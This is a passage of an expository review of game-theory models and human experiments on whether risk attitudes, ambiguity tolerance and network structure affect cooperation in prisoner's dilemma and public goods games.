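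In other prisoner's dilemmas, the effect of the noise can depend more strongly on how many people cooperate. Wang and colleagues find that moderate noise can then create a second stable outcome, in which cooperators and defectors coexist, while universal defection remains stable. Stronger noise can make coexistence the only stable outcome.

In the donation game above, with a σ² of 4 and weak selection (s = 0.01), the cost has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 20. If the shocks are Gaussian, the cost is negative in about 48% of generations, so cooperating yields a higher payoff than defecting almost half the time. Cooperation survives here mainly because the game is often no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Wang and colleagues note that under strong selection the noise needs to be only about as large as the average payoffs.

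## What experiments with people show

None of the experiments below tests the network model of Yu and colleagues as a whole, but they do test parts of it.

### Do risk-averse people cooperate more?

Glöckner and Hilbig (2012), in *Risk is relative*, argue that whether cooperation or defection is riskier depends on how favourable a game is to cooperation. Where most people cooperate, defection has the more variable outcome, because a defector gains once but may then face retaliation. Cooperation is the riskier choice where most people defect.

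In the first experiment, 96 students in Bonn played a prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds with one partner and 20 with another. Each player earned 200 points if both cooperated and 100 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 300 and the cooperator 50. The students also made ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, and the number of safe choices measured their risk aversion. In the first 20 rounds, players cooperated about 70% of the time, and more risk-averse players cooperated slightly more. The correlation was 0.21, so risk aversion accounted for about 4% of the variation in cooperation between people.

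The second experiment, with 73 students, compared two versions of the game. Mutual cooperation paid 285 and mutual defection 60 in the favourable version, compared with 185 and 160 in the unfavourable one. Risk aversion correlated with cooperation at 0.41 in the favourable version and −0.03 in the unfavourable one. The difference between these correlations has a p-value of 0.028 in a one-sided test and 0.054 in a two-sided test. But a regression on individual choices also found a difference (p = 0.018), as did a reanalysis of another team's data.

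Retaliation in later rounds is a better explanation for this difference than the variance of payoffs in a single round, especially since the link with risk aversion appeared only when students expected their partner to cooperate. The variance can't explain it because defection is only slightly riskier than cooperation in both versions. In the favourable version, a cooperator earns 235 points less if the partner defects, and a defector earns 240 less. In the unfavourable version, the differences are 135 and 140.

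Earlier experiments had found a negative link or none. Sabater-Grande and Georgantzis (2002), in *Accounting for risk aversion in repeated prisoners’ dilemma games*, found that mutual cooperation was less common among risk-averse players. However, they matched people with partners of similar risk aversion, so a cautious player's low cooperation may partly have been a response to an equally cautious partner. Glöckner and Hilbig also cite two experiments with weak results, by Dolbear and Lave in 1966 and by de Heus and colleagues in 2010. Ordering the results by how much people cooperated gives some support to their argument:

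| Experiment | Average cooperation | Link between risk aversion and cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Glöckner and Hilbig, unfavourable game | 28% | none (−0.03) |
| Dolbear and Lave | 31% | slightly negative, not significant |
| Sabater-Grande and Georgantzis | 47% | negative |
| de Heus and colleagues | 53% | slightly negative, not significant |
| Glöckner and Hilbig, first experiment | about 70% | positive (0.21) |
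| Glöckner and Hilbig, favourable game | 80% | positive (0.41) |

Other experiments on repeated games have had mixed results. Davis, Ivanov and Korenok (2015), in *Individual characteristics and behavior in repeated games*, tested risk attitude alongside traits such as patience and altruism. They found surprisingly few systematic relationships, and none involving risk attitude. Experiments by Anna Dreber, Eugenio Proto and their colleagues also found no reliable link between risk attitude and cooperation. In contrast, *The effect of nonlinear utility on behaviour in repeated prisoner’s dilemmas* predicted that risk aversion would help cooperation, and its experiment found that it did. Concave utility had no such effect, so a curved utility function and an attitude to risk may be different things.

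### Cooperating against a random loss

In *Cooperative protection against stochastic losses*, Köke, Lange and Nicklisch (2026) report an experiment from 2014 in which 280 students in Hamburg faced a shared danger. In each round, every member of a group of four had 25 tokens and could pay 5 to reduce a loss that would hit either everyone or no one. The experiment had four versions:

| What each cooperator achieved | Cooperation | Risk-averse participants |
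|---|---|---|
| Cut a certain loss of 10 by 2 | 26% | 68% |
| Cut a loss of 20, which had a 50% chance of occurring, by 4 | 38% | 47% |
| Cut the 50% chance of losing 20 by 10 percentage points | 59% | 67% |
| The same, with feedback on how many cooperators would have prevented the loss | 54% | 61% |

After the game, participants chose one of six gambles, and Köke and colleagues classed those who picked one of the four safest as risk-averse. Random assignment happened to put fewer risk-averse people in the second group. This could have distorted the comparison between versions, but after accounting for risk attitudes, Köke and colleagues still found more cooperation in the versions that reduced the chance of a loss.

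Risk attitude had no statistically significant effect on cooperation, but the estimates don't rule one out. For example, when the loss was certain, people who weren't risk-averse cooperated 5 percentage points less than risk-averse people, with a standard error of 7 points. The true difference could plausibly be anything from 19 points less to 9 points more.

In a single round, risk aversion also gave participants no reason to cooperate. When cooperation reduced the size of a possible loss, defecting left a participant 5 tokens better off than cooperating if no loss occurred and 1 token better off if it did, so no attitude to risk could favour cooperating. When cooperation reduced the chance of a loss, a fully risk-averse person with the decision weights of Yu and colleagues would value the reduction at 4 tokens, but cooperating cost 5. Cooperating could benefit a participant only by influencing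 what others did later. The experiment therefore doesn't test cases in which risk aversion alone would make cooperation the better choice.

Luck affected what people did next. Among participants who had cooperated to reduce the chance of a loss, 89% cooperated again if no loss occurred, but only 80% did after a loss. A loss in one round gave them no new information about the odds in the next. Individuals who copy others in the models of Nakamura and of Yu and colleagues would ignore such luck because they value the whole gamble, not its latest outcome.

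Risk in the environment can also change cooperation without any difference in risk attitudes. In *Risk and Cooperation*, Vesely and Wengström (2017) found that random payoffs prevented the usual decline of cooperation in a public goods game, whether the players' luck was shared or independent.

One experiment came closer to the models' random punishment by letting players punish each other after a single prisoner's dilemma. A punishment took €2 from its target in one version, and either €1 or €3 with equal probability in the other. Risk-averse people were equally likely to cooperate in both versions. But the uncertainty was about the size of a punishment, whereas in the models it is about whether any punishment occurs.

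### Risk or ambiguity?

A player rarely knows the probability that a stranger will cooperate. Vives and FeldmanHall (2018), in *Tolerance to ambiguous uncertainty predicts prosocial behavior*, therefore measured attitudes to risk and to ambiguity separately. Participants chose between a sure payment and a draw from a bag of red and blue chips. In some choices they knew the mix of colours, and in others the experimenters hid part of it. The value of a draw with a prize v was

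(p − βA/2) × v^α

where p is the chance of winning, A is the hidden share of the chips, α measures attitude to risk and β measures aversion to ambiguity. With half the chips hidden and a true chance of 50%, someone with β = 1 acts as if the chance were 25%.

In the first experiment, 103 people played a public goods game. In each round they either kept $8 or put it into a pool, which was doubled and divided among four players. At the start, a one-standard-deviation increase in tolerance of ambiguity roughly doubled the odds of contributing. This effect had almost vanished by the twentieth round, after participants had seen how others behaved. Risk attitude had no significant effect.

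The third experiment, a prisoner's dilemma played online by 60 people, found a similar pattern. Cooperation was about 10 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of ambiguity tolerance, and risk attitude again did not predict it. When participants could look up a partner's past choices, the link with ambiguity tolerance was no longer statistically significant. But that estimate is very imprecise, and is compatible with each standard deviation of tolerance halving the odds of cooperation or nearly doubling them.

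Risk attitude had no effect in these two games, as the theory predicts. A contributor to the pool got back $4 of the $8, so contributing cost $4 whatever the others did. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting paid $0.10 more whatever the partner did, which makes it a donation game with b = 0.40 and c = 0.10, plus a constant. In such games, uncertainty about what others will do gives a risk-averse person no reason to prefer either choice.

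The same reasoning applies to ambiguity, so the effect of ambiguity tolerance must have another cause. Vives and FeldmanHall suggest that tolerant people are more optimistic about others. Optimism would matter to someone willing to cooperate as long as others do.

Trust is a better test because handing money to a stranger is risky and keeping it is safe. In the second experiment, 37 people decided how much of $10 to entrust to each of several partners. Risk attitude again had no significant effect on how much they entrusted. People who tolerated ambiguity entrusted more, but only to partners who rarely gave anything back.

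Bellucci, Münte and Park (2022), in *Influences of social uncertainty and serotonin on gambling decisions*, cite several other trust experiments in which neither surveys of risk attitude nor choices between lotteries predicted trust. In their own two experiments, with 31 and 23 men, participants accepted more gambles when another person decided the outcome than when a coin toss did, although the possible gains and losses were the same. The other person had nothing to gain from either outcome. Earlier studies found that people may be more cautious when a partner can profit from betraying them than they are with a lottery. A person's attitude to lotteries may therefore be a poor guide to how they value a gamble that depends on someone else, which could be one reason it did not predict trust.

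### Does the benefit-to-cost threshold hold?

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) tested the rule that cooperation succeeds when b/c exceeds k, the number of neighbours. They arranged people in rings. Each player made one choice that applied to all neighbours, then saw what every neighbour did and earned.

In the laboratory, 109 people played 50 rounds with b/c = 6 and two neighbours each. Cooperation stayed high when they kept the same neighbours and declined when the experimenters reshuffled everyone after each round. Online, 1,163 people played 15 rounds in groups of about 24, with b/c and k each set to 2, 4 or 6. Cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game when b/c was above k and kept falling otherwise. Cooperators formed clusters only when b/c was above k, as the theory predicts.

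Rand and colleagues used the rule for very large networks, but the exact formula for finite networks gives the same predictions here. For 24 people, the formula requires ratios of 2.2, 5.5 and 11 for two, four and six neighbours. Ratios of 4 and 6 with two neighbours, and a ratio of 6 with four, are the only combinations that satisfy either the rule or the formula, and they satisfy both.

The formula concerns a lone cooperator, but the experimental groups started with many cooperators, and Rand and colleagues measured whether cooperation lasted. Their result supports b/c > k as a guide to stability, though they didn't measure a fixation probability.

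*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports a larger experiment that found no benefit from networks. The researchers placed 625 Spanish school students on a lattice with four neighbours each and another 604 on a network with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. Cooperation started at around 60% and fell to around 30% on both.

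The rule predicts that cooperation should succeed in this experiment, because Rand and colleagues calculate that the payoffs were equivalent to a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5.67, above the average number of neighbours on either network. They point out that the experiment had only one group on each network, and so provided only two independent observations. They also point out that teenagers may have experimented more with their choices, and frequent experimentation breaks up clusters of cooperators. In their own study, cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5% of the time when b/c was above k and 14% otherwise.

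Another possible explanation for the uneven network is that the true threshold is higher than the average number of neighbours. This can't explain the lattice, where the exact formula gives a threshold of only about 4.04.

### Do people copy whoever earns more?

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues also found that differences in payoff did not predict what the students did next, even though students could see what their neighbours had earned. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Those who had just defected were not, and if anything cooperated less when more of their neighbours had cooperated. The researchers call this pattern moody conditional cooperation.

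This result is a problem for the theory of risk attitudes on networks. If people respond to what their neighbours do and ignore what their neighbours earn, their attitude to a neighbour's risky payoff doesn't affect their choices. A risk-averse person might still avoid defecting for fear of punishment, but they would then be judging their own prospects, and modelling that would need different equations.

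Cooperation in the experiments of Rand and colleagues followed the rule b/c > k, but this doesn't prove that people copy successful neighbours. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it could produce the same threshold without comparing themselves with anyone. Rand and colleagues note that when b/c exceeds k, one cooperating neighbour is enough for a cooperator to come out ahead. With four neighbours and b/c = 6, for example, a cooperator pays 4c and receives 6c from that neighbour.

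Researchers disagree about whether cooperation spreads from person to person. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* reports that it did not spread in public goods games on fixed networks. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, conclude from earlier laboratory experiments that it clearly does, on both fixed and reshuffled networks. Even if cooperation does spread, that is weaker evidence than the theory requires, because people can imitate a neighbour's cooperation without considering whether it benefited the neighbour.

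### The trouble with measuring risk attitude

The experiments measured risk attitude in different ways. Glöckner and Hilbig counted safe choices, Vives and FeldmanHall fitted a curve to choices between lotteries, and Köke and colleagues used a single choice with an average payoff of 38 cents. Different measures often correlate only weakly across people, so a null result with one of them doesn't rule out an effect of risk attitude.

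Suppose two tests of risk aversion correlate at 0.25. If both measure it equally well and their errors are independent, each correlates with actual risk aversion at √0.25, or 0.5. A true correlation of 0.4 between risk aversion and cooperation would then appear as 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation, researchers need about 47 people if it is 0.4 and about 194 if it is 0.2. The larger number is more than took part in either of Glöckner and Hilbig's experiments.

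Some people's answers can't be used to measure their attitudes to risk or ambiguity. In Vives and FeldmanHall's online experiment, the model couldn't estimate one or both of these attitudes for 30 of the 100 people recruited. In their first laboratory experiment, they excluded only 3 of 110 people for this reason. If people who answer carelessly or inconsistently also cooperate differently, leaving them out could bias the result.

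A single number may also be too simple to describe a person's attitude to risk. According to Jaramillo-Gutiérrez, Parravano and their co-authors, the lottery test that Sabater-Grande and Georgantzis used measures both how willing people are on average to choose risky options and how strongly they respond when risk pays better. Two people could have the same average and still react differently to a rise in the rewards of defection. The network model can't represent that difference because it describes risk preference with a single number, A.

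### What a direct test would require

No experiment described here combined measuring people's risk attitudes, using those attitudes to assign positions on a network, and varying b/c. Rand and colleagues varied b/c and the number of neighbours but did not report risk attitudes. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used a network with hubs, but they tested only one set of payoffs and did not measure risk attitudes. The prediction that a hub's risk attitude usually matters more than other people's therefore remains untested.

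Hubs, the people with many neighbours, are scarce. The distribution of neighbours that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used implies that only about 17 of their 604 students had ten or more. They found no significant relationship between how many neighbours a student had and how often that student cooperated, but they warn that they had too little data on hubs to draw firm conclusions. Many small networks, each with its own hub, would provide more evidence about hubs than one large network.

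Measurement error would weaken the placement too. If a test correlates with the true attitude at 0.5, people who score two standard deviations below the average for risk-seeking are on average only one standard deviation below it. If scores are normally distributed, about one in eight of these people would be more risk-seeking than average. Researchers could reduce this error by combining several tests. They could also avoid measuring risk attitudes by changing the odds of punishment that each person sees, which has the same effect in the model of Yu and colleagues.

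Even then, no laboratory experiment could directly test the fixation probabilities under weak selection. In the earlier example of 100 people on a complete graph, full risk aversion raises a lone cooperator's chance of taking over by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 250,000 sessions of 100 people for each attitude. A feasible experiment would have to examine individual choices, testing whether people copy the neighbour who earns more and whether risk-averse people do so less often when that neighbour's payoff could have been much lower.
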